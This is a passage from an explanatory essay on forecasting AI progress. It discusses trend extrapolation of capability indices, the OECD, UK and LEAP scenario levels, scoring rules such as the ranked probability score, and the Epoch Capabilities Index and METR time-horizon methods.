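|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | July 2025 | 94% |
| July 2023 | Polynomial curve | October 2026 | |
| October 2023 | Reader's chart | July 2026 | 98% |
| December 2023 | GPT-4 | January 2025 | 88% |

The four dates differ by up to 21 months, even though they all come from one person's ratings within seven months. GPT-4's second extrapolation had six more months of data than its first but missed by more, because the countdown had just jumped from 56% to 64%.

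Thompson himself gives a percentage but no date. He came closest to a forecast in February 2025, when the countdown was at about 88% and he said it would reach 100% as soon as there were humanoid robots running models that handle text, images and sound. Such robots exist now, and the countdown is at 98%. He withholds the last 2% because the average person can assemble IKEA furniture, while Gemini Robotics 2 screwed in a light bulb in only 36% of attempts, though it unscrewed one in 92%.

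Thompson has also criticised the AGI Score, mainly because its standard is a well-educated adult instead of an average one and it leaves out physical abilities. His index put GPT-4 at 48% and stood at 94% when GPT-5 appeared. A straight line through those two figures reaches 100% around the end of November 2025, more than three years earlier than a line through the AGI Score's figures for the same two releases.

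### Four separate errors

These forecasts go wrong for different reasons, and the remedy for one doesn't help with the others.

| Error | What happens | Effect on the date | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal steps | A point stands for more progress in one part of the scale than in another | Too early or too late | Redraw the line with other labels in the same order |
| Ceiling | Fields with full marks can't add to the total | Too early if the line starts before they fill up, too late if it starts afterwards | Count how many of the past gains came from fields that are now full |
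| Hard last field | The total waits for one field that improves slowly or not at all | Too early | Draw a line for each field |
| New driver of progress | The method that produced past gains gives way to another | Too early or too late | Ask what caused each gain and whether it can continue |

The first three can look identical from the score alone. Thompson's countdown may have flattened because the last points are larger, because language models have nothing more to add, or because robots have trouble with furniture. Telling these apart requires tracking performance on the task itself. If robots' success rate at screwing in light bulbs rises from 36% to 80% in a year while the countdown stays at 98%, the scale has flattened even though the technology is still improving.

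The fourth error is the hardest to spot in advance. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) compares language models' scores on four tests before and after reasoning models arrived. In 2023 and 2024, a single factor accounted for 92% of the differences between models, so a model that did well on one test did well on the others. With reasoning models included, that factor's share fell to 64%, and a second factor accounted for almost all the rest, because models had begun to improve in a way that the earlier scores barely reflected.

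GPT-4 came before that change and GPT-5 came after it. GPT-4 struggled with simple logic puzzles, and Khoja and Hiscott credit reasoning models with much of the improvement since. A forecaster who draws a line through the two scores therefore averages progress from before and after the new method, and assumes the same mixture until 2029. If the next large gain comes from continual learning, the total may stay flat for a while and then jump by ten points. Hanson's experts made the opposite mistake, because the twenty years they looked back on included very little of the deep learning that came next.

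### When a line is still worth drawing

Forecasts of test scores can be quite accurate over a single year. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, compares a survey's median predictions with the results on five fixed tests. Four of the tests use percentages.

| Test | Best score when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
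|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |

On the fifth test, which covered machine learning research, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The forecasters were too high on one test, too low by 13 and 20 points on two, and nearly exact on the other two. They used judgement, and extending a trend line might have done worse. On FrontierMath, for example, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24%, and a trend line fitted to the scores before o3 would have been almost flat.

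These forecasts had several advantages over a line to 100% on the AGI Score. The tests and marking stayed the same, the period was short, and the forecasts predicted the score on a given date rather than the date of a perfect score. Forecasters can also predict an anchored index's score on a given date. Extrapolating the two published AGI Scores to December 2026 gives 68 to 78% across the three sets of labels. Extrapolating them to 100% gives dates that span four years, because the line extends 42 months beyond data that cover only 29 months.

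Extrapolating scores doesn't strictly require equal steps between them. If the same raters had scored ten models over several years and the scores had risen in a straight line, that trend would be evidence about next year's score, even if nobody knew how much capability a point represented. It would be weaker evidence about the top of the scale, where fields reach the maximum score and the last descriptions may be much harder to meet.

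The forecaster also needs to know which score corresponds to the event being forecast. Lifland and colleagues, for example, could not say what length of task their Automated Coder should be able to complete. In their 2026 update they added a forecast based on how much AI speeds up coding, because they are much less uncertain about the speed-up that an Automated Coder would bring. Each author gave weights to three ways of estimating the date, and their model combines the results.

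## Levels as forecasting questions and scenarios

Forecasters don't need the steps between levels to be equal if they ask how likely AI is to reach a given level by a given date. On the invented robotics scale, a robot reaches level 5 when it can clear and wipe the table in a kitchen it has never seen, and forecasters could ask how likely that is by the end of 2028. Someone can answer 70% without judging how far level 5 is from level 4 or level 6, and renumbering the levels wouldn't change the answer.

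Forecasters can ask this about every level on a scale. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It has asked them how AI will rank by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver devised to grade technologies by their effect on society. The table gives the experts' average answers from spring 2026, as reported in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

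| Level by 2040 | Chance of exactly this level | Chance of this level or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or below: technology of the decade, like credit cards, or less | 30% | 100% |
| 8: technology of the century, like electricity | 35% | 70% |
| 9: technology of the millennium, like agriculture | 24% | 35% |
| 10: an epoch, like the rise of humans | 11% | 11% |

The last column uses only the order of the levels. The experts gave AI a 35% chance of mattering at least as much as agriculture did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported 32% for the summer of 2025.

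The institute also reports that the experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. Taking a mean treats the steps between levels as equal, so a move from 7 to 8 counts as much as a move from 9 to 10. But Silver meant the scale to be roughly logarithmic. If each level stands for ten times the impact of the one below, the move from 9 to 10 is a hundred times larger than the move from 7 to 8.

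### The OECD's four scenarios

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) uses the OECD's nine indicators to describe four possible futures. In the first, progress stops soon after 2025, as gains in the speed of passenger aircraft did after about 1960. In the second, it slows, as the discovery of antibiotics did once researchers had found the easy ones. In the third, it continues at its recent pace, as progress in computer chips did for five decades under Moore's law. In the fourth, it accelerates, as the fall in the cost of reading DNA did after 2000.

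| Ability | Late 2024 | 2030: stalls | 2030: slows | 2030: continues | 2030: accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
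| Manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

These scenarios assume that the abilities keep improving at roughly their present rates relative to one another. Eight variants relax that assumption. In "Forgetful AI", for instance, progress continues but memory stays at 3, which also keeps social interaction at 2 and problem solving at 3.

Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities for their four scenarios because they consider the future of AI too uncertain. The experts they consulted mostly expected something like the second or third scenario, but all thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. The scenarios are useful to a ministry that wants to test a policy against several futures, but they can't be right or wrong as a forecast, since almost any outcome in 2030 will resemble one of them.

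A reader can turn the table into forecasts by assigning each scenario a probability. Suppose the four scenarios are given 5%, 40%, 40% and 15%. Language reaches at least 4 in all but the first, so the chance of that is 95%. Problem solving reaches at least 4 only in the last two, so the chance is 55%. The language question would be a poor test of whether progress has slowed, because the answer is yes in both the second and the third scenario.

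### Different futures with the same score

To make the scenarios more concrete, Hobbs and colleagues also estimate time horizons for mid-2030. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that AI completes more than half the time.

| Type of task | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over a month |
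| Hard mathematics | 3 hours | 17 days | Over a month | Over a month |
| Science questions at PhD level | 1 day | Over a month | 1 month | Over a month |
| Using a computer | 3 minutes | 3 hours | Over a month | Over a month |
| Using websites | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days | Over a month |
| Simulated robot arm | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days | Over a month |
| Driving without help | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |

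Language scores 4 whether progress slows or continues, even though the software tasks AI can complete are twelve times longer if progress continues. An AI that can do two days of programming is an assistant that somebody has to brief and check, while one that can do 24 days of programming can carry out a whole project. Seven of the nine abilities differ by a level between the two scenarios, so the full profile distinguishes them, but someone who followed only language and social interaction would see no difference.

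The time horizons for science questions are longer in the scenario where progress slows than in the one where it continues, which is presumably a mistake. Horizons given in days also seem to count 24 hours per day. The stalled scenario doubles the 2025 software figure to 4 hours, so the starting point was about 2 hours. Doubling that every seven months from October 2025 gives about 560 hours by mid-2030, which is 23 days of 24 hours, or 14 weeks of 40 hours. The written description of the scenario with seven-month doublings refers to tasks that take a person roughly a month.

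Even so, a time horizon can show that a scenario is already out of date when a level can't. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) reports that leading models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours by February 2026, the month the OECD published the scenarios. That is three times the length given in the stalled scenario for mid-2030, so progress had not stalled, at least for software.

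The OECD's levels are also too coarse to show small gains. Creativity, knowledge, vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence have the same scores whether progress stalls or slows. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the two scenarios in a separate row, which gives the change as "≈ 0" if progress stalls and "<1" if it slows. On a scale of whole levels, a change under 1 can only mean that AI improves without reaching the next description. That could be a trivial gain or one just short of the next level, and nobody will be able to check it in 2030 because no description defines a score such as 3.5.

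Each level on these scales combines requirements on several dimensions (four for vision), so the OECD could record partial progress better by reporting, for example, that AI meets two of the four requirements for level 4. A forecaster could then ask about each requirement separately.

### One scale for all cognitive work

The UK Government Office for Science takes a simpler approach. Its scenarios for 2030 use a single scale with three levels, and more than one scenario can share a level.

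| AI in 2030 | Scenarios at this level |
|---|---|
| Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn: limited adoption and little economic gain. Open Frontier: wide adoption, considerable job losses, and harms that security measures struggle to contain |
| Matches most people at most cognitive tasks and beats them in some areas | Augmented Growth: people stay involved in most tasks and the economy booms. Transformation Economy: AI pushes people out of most tasks, and the profits largely go abroad |
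| Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off: strong growth, widespread job losses, and severe risks from systems that don't act as intended |

Pairing scenarios this way shows that a level of capability doesn't determine what happens to jobs or growth. The OECD's scenarios differ only in capability, so readers can more easily forget that two countries with the same AI could fare very differently.

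The British levels would be hard to use as forecasting questions, however. An AI that beats people at 30% of cognitive tasks and equals them at another 40% fits both the first description and the second. The human baseline also changes across the levels, from people in general to most people to experts. Anyone judging the level would need a list of cognitive tasks and a rule such as "the highest description that the AI meets".

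The two sets of scenarios differ at both ends. The lowest British level describes slower progress rather than a halt, and the Office expects capabilities to keep increasing. At the top, Take-Off requires AI to beat experts. The OECD's scale can show this only as "more than 5", the entry Hobbs and colleagues use in a variant called "Superintelligence".

The Office doesn't estimate how likely its scenarios are either, and the fact that two of the five involve slow progress doesn't make slow progress 40% likely. For the original set, made in 2023, the Office combined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 possibilities. It removed implausible combinations, leaving 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. They could have passed over a very likely future because it was too similar to another.

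### Slow, moderate or rapid progress

LEAP does collect numerical answers. In its first survey, Murphy and colleagues gave the panel three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, each about a page long. The table gives shortened versions.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | Half the jobs that take a person about 8 hours | Nearly all jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
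| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely a new solution to a hard problem | Rapid improvements to existing technology, with human assistants | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher could release after normal editing | Novels that could win a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any American home, as fast as most people | Do the same in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |
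| Self-driving cars | None that can drive everywhere | Go anywhere a human driver can | 99.9% safer than human drivers |

An ability counts if some AI system has it, whether or not anyone uses it. The system must be about as reliable as a professional was in 2025 and cost no more than that person's pay for the same working time.

Each of these descriptions covers several abilities, as the OECD's levels do, so AI could match the "rapid" description in programming and the "slow" one in robotics. Murphy and colleagues anticipated this and asked people to choose the description that fits best overall. In 2030, two panelists who agree about every ability may therefore choose different descriptions because one gives more weight to robotics.

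The average expert's answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. Murphy and colleagues at first reported these as the chances of each scenario, but their question was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one at the end of 2030. Why the difference matters is the subject of a critique by titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The share she should expect is

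$$0.23 \times 0.9 + 0.77 \times 0.2 = 0.36$$

So her correct answer is 36%, not 23%. If she answered 23% with the same view of the panel, she would be giving rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

Nobody knows which question the respondents had in mind. At least one superforecaster has admitted to misreading it, and titotal suspects that many others did too, since the descriptions ran to more than three pages and the question wasn't repeated at the end. The institute has corrected its wording but defends the question, arguing that a panel's vote can be checked in 2030, while a private opinion about what happened can't. That is a good reason to ask about the vote, but not to leave out the direct question, and titotal recommends asking both.

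A later study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), used nearly the same three descriptions and asked directly for the probability of each. The average economist gave 61% to moderate or rapid progress combined, compared with 72% from LEAP's experts. The gap may come from the wording, but the people and dates also differed.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, also objects to the lowest level. Murphy and colleagues summarise slow progress as a plateau close to the AI of 2025. Bouchard considers the description wildly optimistic, mainly because of its robots, and puts the chance of AI achieving all of it by the end of 2030 below one in a thousand. Because people choose the closest description, "slow" also covers every outcome in which AI falls short of it. A fourth option, "less than slow", would have separated those outcomes from the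 one described.

For programming, however, AI may have met the slow description within a year. A time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 is longer than the 8-hour jobs in that description, though real freelance jobs are messier than test tasks. Todd found that experts had underestimated recent progress, and reports that a better guide was to take what AI company leaders said would happen in six months and allow six to 18 months.

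Described levels are also useful as conditions for other forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expects the FBI to report $46 billion of cybercrime losses in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and $70 billion if it is rapid. The forecast chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years rises from 2% with slow progress to 10% with rapid progress. Experts can make these forecasts without knowing how far apart "slow" and "rapid" are. But they could agree on the level and still disagree about its consequences. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreements about the economy came mostly from different views of what very capable AI would do to it, and less from how soon they expected such AI to arrive.

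### Who decides which level AI has reached

Someone has to judge which level an AI system has reached, whereas a computer usually produces a test score. Forecasters therefore have to predict that judgement as well as the technology.

| Question | Who decides | What counts as the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The OECD's level for an ability | The OECD's experts | The published level |
| OpenAI's risk level for its models | OpenAI | The level it reports |
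| LEAP: slow, moderate or rapid progress | The LEAP panel, in December 2030 | The share of votes for each |
| LEAP: whether artificial general intelligence exists | The LEAP panel | Whether more than half say yes |
| LEAP: best score on FrontierMath | Epoch AI, or independent experts if it has no credible result | The score |
| LEAP: Technological Richter Scale | Nobody | None |

In December 2030, the institute will ask the panel, "Which scenario best matches the level of AI capabilities progress to date?" If too few of the original experts remain, it will recruit others in the same proportions: 40% from computer science, 35% from policy, 15% from industry and 10% from economics. The panelists will partly be judging their own forecasts, and anyone who predicted slow progress may be reluctant to vote for "rapid". They may also have raised their standards by then. The descriptions partly guard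 against this by referring repeatedly to the professionals, publishers and record labels of 2025.

A majority vote gives a clear yes or no, but it can flip when a few people change their minds. LEAP's question on artificial general intelligence uses a majority vote. To qualify, a commercial system has to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance of a majority agreeing that such a system exists before 2100 and, if that happens, expects it in 2050. Because the 2050 date is conditional, the overall chance by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. It passes 50% only in the late 2050s, which is later than a reader who overlooked the condition would conclude.

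The Technological Richter Scale question has no resolution because the institute considers it inherently subjective. The institute offered ten $200 prizes for the most thoughtful explanations instead of scoring the answers. Such a question can be used to track changes in opinion, but not to determine which forecasters were right.

LEAP's more technical questions are a good model for a level question because their rules set out in advance what to do if something goes wrong. For FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, the rules cover a change in the problems, the lack of a recent result and the possibility that a model trained on the answers. A question about the OECD's levels would need similar rules. For example, the question could be whether AI will score 4 or higher for problem solving, with the systems available in December 2030 judged against the level descriptions of June 2025.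 The rules should also specify whether a system must meet all or only most of a description, how long to wait for the OECD to publish a rating, and who will decide if the OECD stops publishing or rewrites the scale.

Delays in confirming an event can affect how a question resolves, even when the event itself is clear. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A proof alone wouldn't settle the question, because LEAP's rules require a report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problems. If AI's share of the work is in doubt, a panel of five mathematicians decides. LEAP also asked about the end of 2027, and that question resolves to "No" without a credible report, even if mathematicians have accepted a proof by then.

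### Levels and test scores in the same survey

The 2025 AI forecasting survey asked the same people about both levels and test scores. According to Epoch AI, 421 people took part. The AI Digest, an explainer site, recruited them mostly through social media and its newsletter. Most said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was much more bullish than most.

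Their median forecasts of test scores were good, and nearly exact on two of the five tests. For the level questions, the survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating on its own scale of catastrophic risk by the end of 2025. The scale had four levels: low, medium, high and critical.

| Risk | Change | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Models acting on their own | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
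| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void |

The *Brier score*, a common way to grade such forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The three forecasts that could be graded scored 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but these results give no sign that the forecasters were as good at forecasting levels as they were at forecasting test scores.

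The persuasion question became void because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025. On weapons, the forecasters mainly underestimated how much models could help people without expertise, and some also expected OpenAI to avoid reporting a higher risk. The forecasters also wrongly expected companies to be reluctant to publish high scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and their forecast was 20 points too low. The publisher's conduct therefore matters for tests too, but a company can't redefine an outside test as it can its own risk levels.

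Forecasting a number also makes it possible to measure how large an error was, while a wrong forecast of a level shows only which side of a threshold AI ended up on. The median forecast for the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion, nearly twice as much. The forecast for the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%.

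A measured quantity can also expose a bad forecast sooner. In April and May 2026, LEAP's median expert predicted that the longest software task AI could complete 80% of the time would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Nobody can check the panel's forecast of slow, moderate or rapid progress until 2030.

Test scores may not settle what people disagree about. In the 2025 survey, those who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that one can expect test scores to improve quickly and still think they are weak evidence of when machines will replace human workers. A question about a described level comes closer to that disagreement, but its resolution is less certain.

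### Grading a forecast over ordered levels

The Brier score handles one yes-or-no question. For a forecast over several ordered levels, the meteorologist Edward Epstein proposed the *ranked probability score* in 1969. In its simplest form it is

$$\mathrm{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} (F_k - O_k)^2$$

where *K* is the number of levels and *F*<sub>*k*</sub> is the forecast probability that AI will be at level *k* or below. *O*<sub>*k*</sub> is 1 if AI turns out to be at level *k* or below, and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

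Suppose two people forecast the OECD's rating for problem solving in 2030. The first uses the earlier probabilities for the four scenarios (5%, 40%, 40% and 15%).

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 0% | 5% | 40% | 40% | 15% |
| Second forecaster | 0% | 40% | 5% | 40% | 15% |

The rating turns out to be 4. Both gave that level 40%, so they would get the same score if only the probability on the correct level counted. But the first put most of the remaining probability on level 3, only one level off, while the second put it on level 2.

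| AI is at this level or below | Outcome | First forecaster | Squared error | Second forecaster | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 5% | 0.003 | 40% | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0 | 45% | 0.203 | 45% | 0.203 |
| 4 | 1 | 85% | 0.023 | 85% | 0.023 |
| **Total** | | | **0.228** | | **0.385** |

Each row is the Brier score for one question about reaching a level, and the ranked probability score is the sum of the rows. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. A forecaster who is certain of the wrong level scores the number of levels they missed by.

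Renumbering the levels doesn't change the score, because the formula uses only their order, but adding levels does. If the OECD split level 3 in two, and both forecasters divided their probability for it equally between the new levels, the gap between their scores would grow from 0.16 to 0.28, because the second forecaster's pessimism would be penalized at one more threshold. The score therefore treats every threshold as equally important, though it doesn't assume that the steps between levels are equal amounts of capability. Designers who think some thresholds matter more can weight them differently, as long as they publish the weights before anyone makes a forecast.

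## Scales estimated from test results

A statistical index uses a formula instead of a rater. AI models take many tests, and a computer finds the capability scores that best explain the results. No expert has to judge whether a system meets a description, so the scores can't be distorted by a rater who raises their standards or stays too close to last year's number.

The two best-known examples are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of tests, and METR's time horizon, which expresses capability as the length of the tasks an AI can complete. Forecasters use both to judge how fast AI is improving. That requires an interval scale, on which equal steps are equal amounts of capability. Both formulas give every step a size, but people disagree about whether the scales meet this requirement.

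### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test can't separate two models that both score close to 0% or both close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, therefore joined about 40 tests of different difficulty into one scale covering about 200 models. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test. The ECI is the public version of this work, and its formula is

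$$s = \sigma(\alpha(C - D)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *s* | The score the formula predicts for a model on a test, from 0 to 1 |
| *C* | The model's capability, which is its ECI |
| *D* | The test's difficulty, which is the capability at which a model would score 50% |
| α | The test's slope, or how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty |
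| σ | The logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1 |

Only the test scores are known at the start. Estimating a model's capability requires knowing how hard its tests were, and estimating a test's difficulty requires knowing how capable the models that took it were. The computer therefore estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for values that predict scores close to the real ones. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, this gives a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch publishes the average with a 90% interval. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

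Many sets of numbers would fit the test scores equally well. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale used the freezing and boiling points of water. Those two scores have no uncertainty because Epoch chose them, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. These fixed points don't describe any performance, unlike the anchors of a judged scale, so a score of 150 means only "as capable as GPT-5".

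### From a test score to a capability gap

To get from a score to a capability, one can turn the formula round:

$$C = D + \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Epoch gives two tests the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, which tests machine learning on unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08. If one model scores 30% and another 70%, the estimated gap in capability between them is therefore larger when the test is WeirdML than when it is ARC-AGI.

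| Test | Slope | Capability at 30% | Capability at 70% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 141.4 | 149.4 | 8 points |
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 134.8 | 156.0 | 21 points |

For the stronger model on ARC-AGI, the logarithm of 0.7/0.3 is 0.85, and dividing that by 0.21 gives 4.0 points above the difficulty. The same lead of 40 percentage points counts for much more on WeirdML, because scores there rise slowly and it takes a larger difference in capability to produce that lead. (In practice Epoch would estimate both models from all their tests at once.)

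Epoch also publishes indices for particular domains. It keeps the tests' difficulties and slopes from the general index and, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, again sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 therefore scores 150 in every domain by definition, even if it is much better at one than another. If a newer model scores 160 in one domain and 155 in another, its lead over GPT-5 is larger in the first, relative to GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same domain. This doesn't show that the newer model is better at the first domain than at the second.

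### Putting people on the scale

To make the numbers easier to interpret, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people, treating each group as if it were another AI model and entering the test scores that published studies report for it. Its results use the original paper's units, in which GPT-5 scores 2.81.

| Group | Score | Comparison with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | AI passed this in late 2022 |
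| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Just below Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Slightly above GPT-5 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

The Lab's 95% interval for the last date, May 2027 to March 2028, is far too narrow for the evidence. Most groups have only two to four scores. The top performer's position rests on two scores of 90%, one from a leading player of the geography test GeoBench and one from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The medallist answered mathematics questions at every level, but the Lab compares the result with AI scores on only the hardest level.

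The Lab also had to leave out eight of its 38 tests, mainly tests of common sense and abstract puzzles, to get the groups into a sensible order. With all 38 included, average people came out as more capable than experts. The formula estimates a test's difficulty from AI models' results, and most of the average people's scores came from tests that are easy for people but have been hard for AI. Experts had mostly taken hard science tests, so they got no credit for common sense.

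Testing every group on everything would help, but it wouldn't remove the problem. Consider an invented person and an invented AI.

| | Abstract puzzles | Expert science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 80% | 25% |
| AI | 20% | 70% |

The puzzle scores imply that the person is more capable, and the science scores imply that the AI is. Because every slope is positive, the formula predicts that the more capable of two test-takers will do better on every test, so no pair of capabilities can fit both columns. Real scores have this pattern too. In the Lab's collection, average people got 77% on the first version of ARC-AGI, while people with or studying for PhDs got 22% on science questions from GPQA Diamond that were outside their own field, less than the 25% they would have got by guessing.

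### Four abilities instead of one

A later version of the human comparison estimates four abilities for each test-taker. The formula weights these abilities separately for each test and adds them up before applying the S-curve, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The researchers also tried a version in which a test requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

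| Ability | Tests that mainly define it | Leading AI in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of chemistry and biology | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, since the leading models haven't taken these tests |

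This profile is more believable than a single rank, but estimating it required extra assumptions because only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and test had a score. Without them, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and set the calculation to favor estimates in which each new release of a model improves on the one before. The second assumption is awkward in an index that people use to measure progress, although the data can override it.

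Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the best models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence. The dates when AI would pass each group also moved, by a few months to years.

### METR's time horizon

METR gives its scale a meaning by using a unit everyone knows, time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR times skilled professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, as they attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. AI systems then try the same tasks, usually six times each, and a program marks the results.

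For each AI, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

$$p = \sigma(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t))$$

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the AI's 50% time horizon and β is the slope. This is the ECI formula with the logarithm of *t* in place of difficulty. For example, an AI might have a horizon of eight hours and odds of success that double each time the task length halves.

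| Length of task for a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The AI's 50% horizon is eight hours and its 80% horizon is two hours. These figures measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI can work by itself. AI systems usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

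A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks close in length to its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. A company with a particular two-hour task may therefore find that GPT-5 succeeds every time or never does.

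METR's human testers knew nothing about the projects beforehand, so what METR calls a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the code well would often need less time.

### Current values and how uncertain they are

In early 2026, horizons became too long for the existing tasks to measure precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, METR had already enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). By May, it was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

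Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. In January Cotra had forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. The result was near the top of the range she expected, though METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

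METR and others have checked how much the horizons depend on METR's methods. METR (2026) tried other curves in March. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the horizons | Estimated by |
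|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the collection happens to include | Often a factor of 2 either way | METR |
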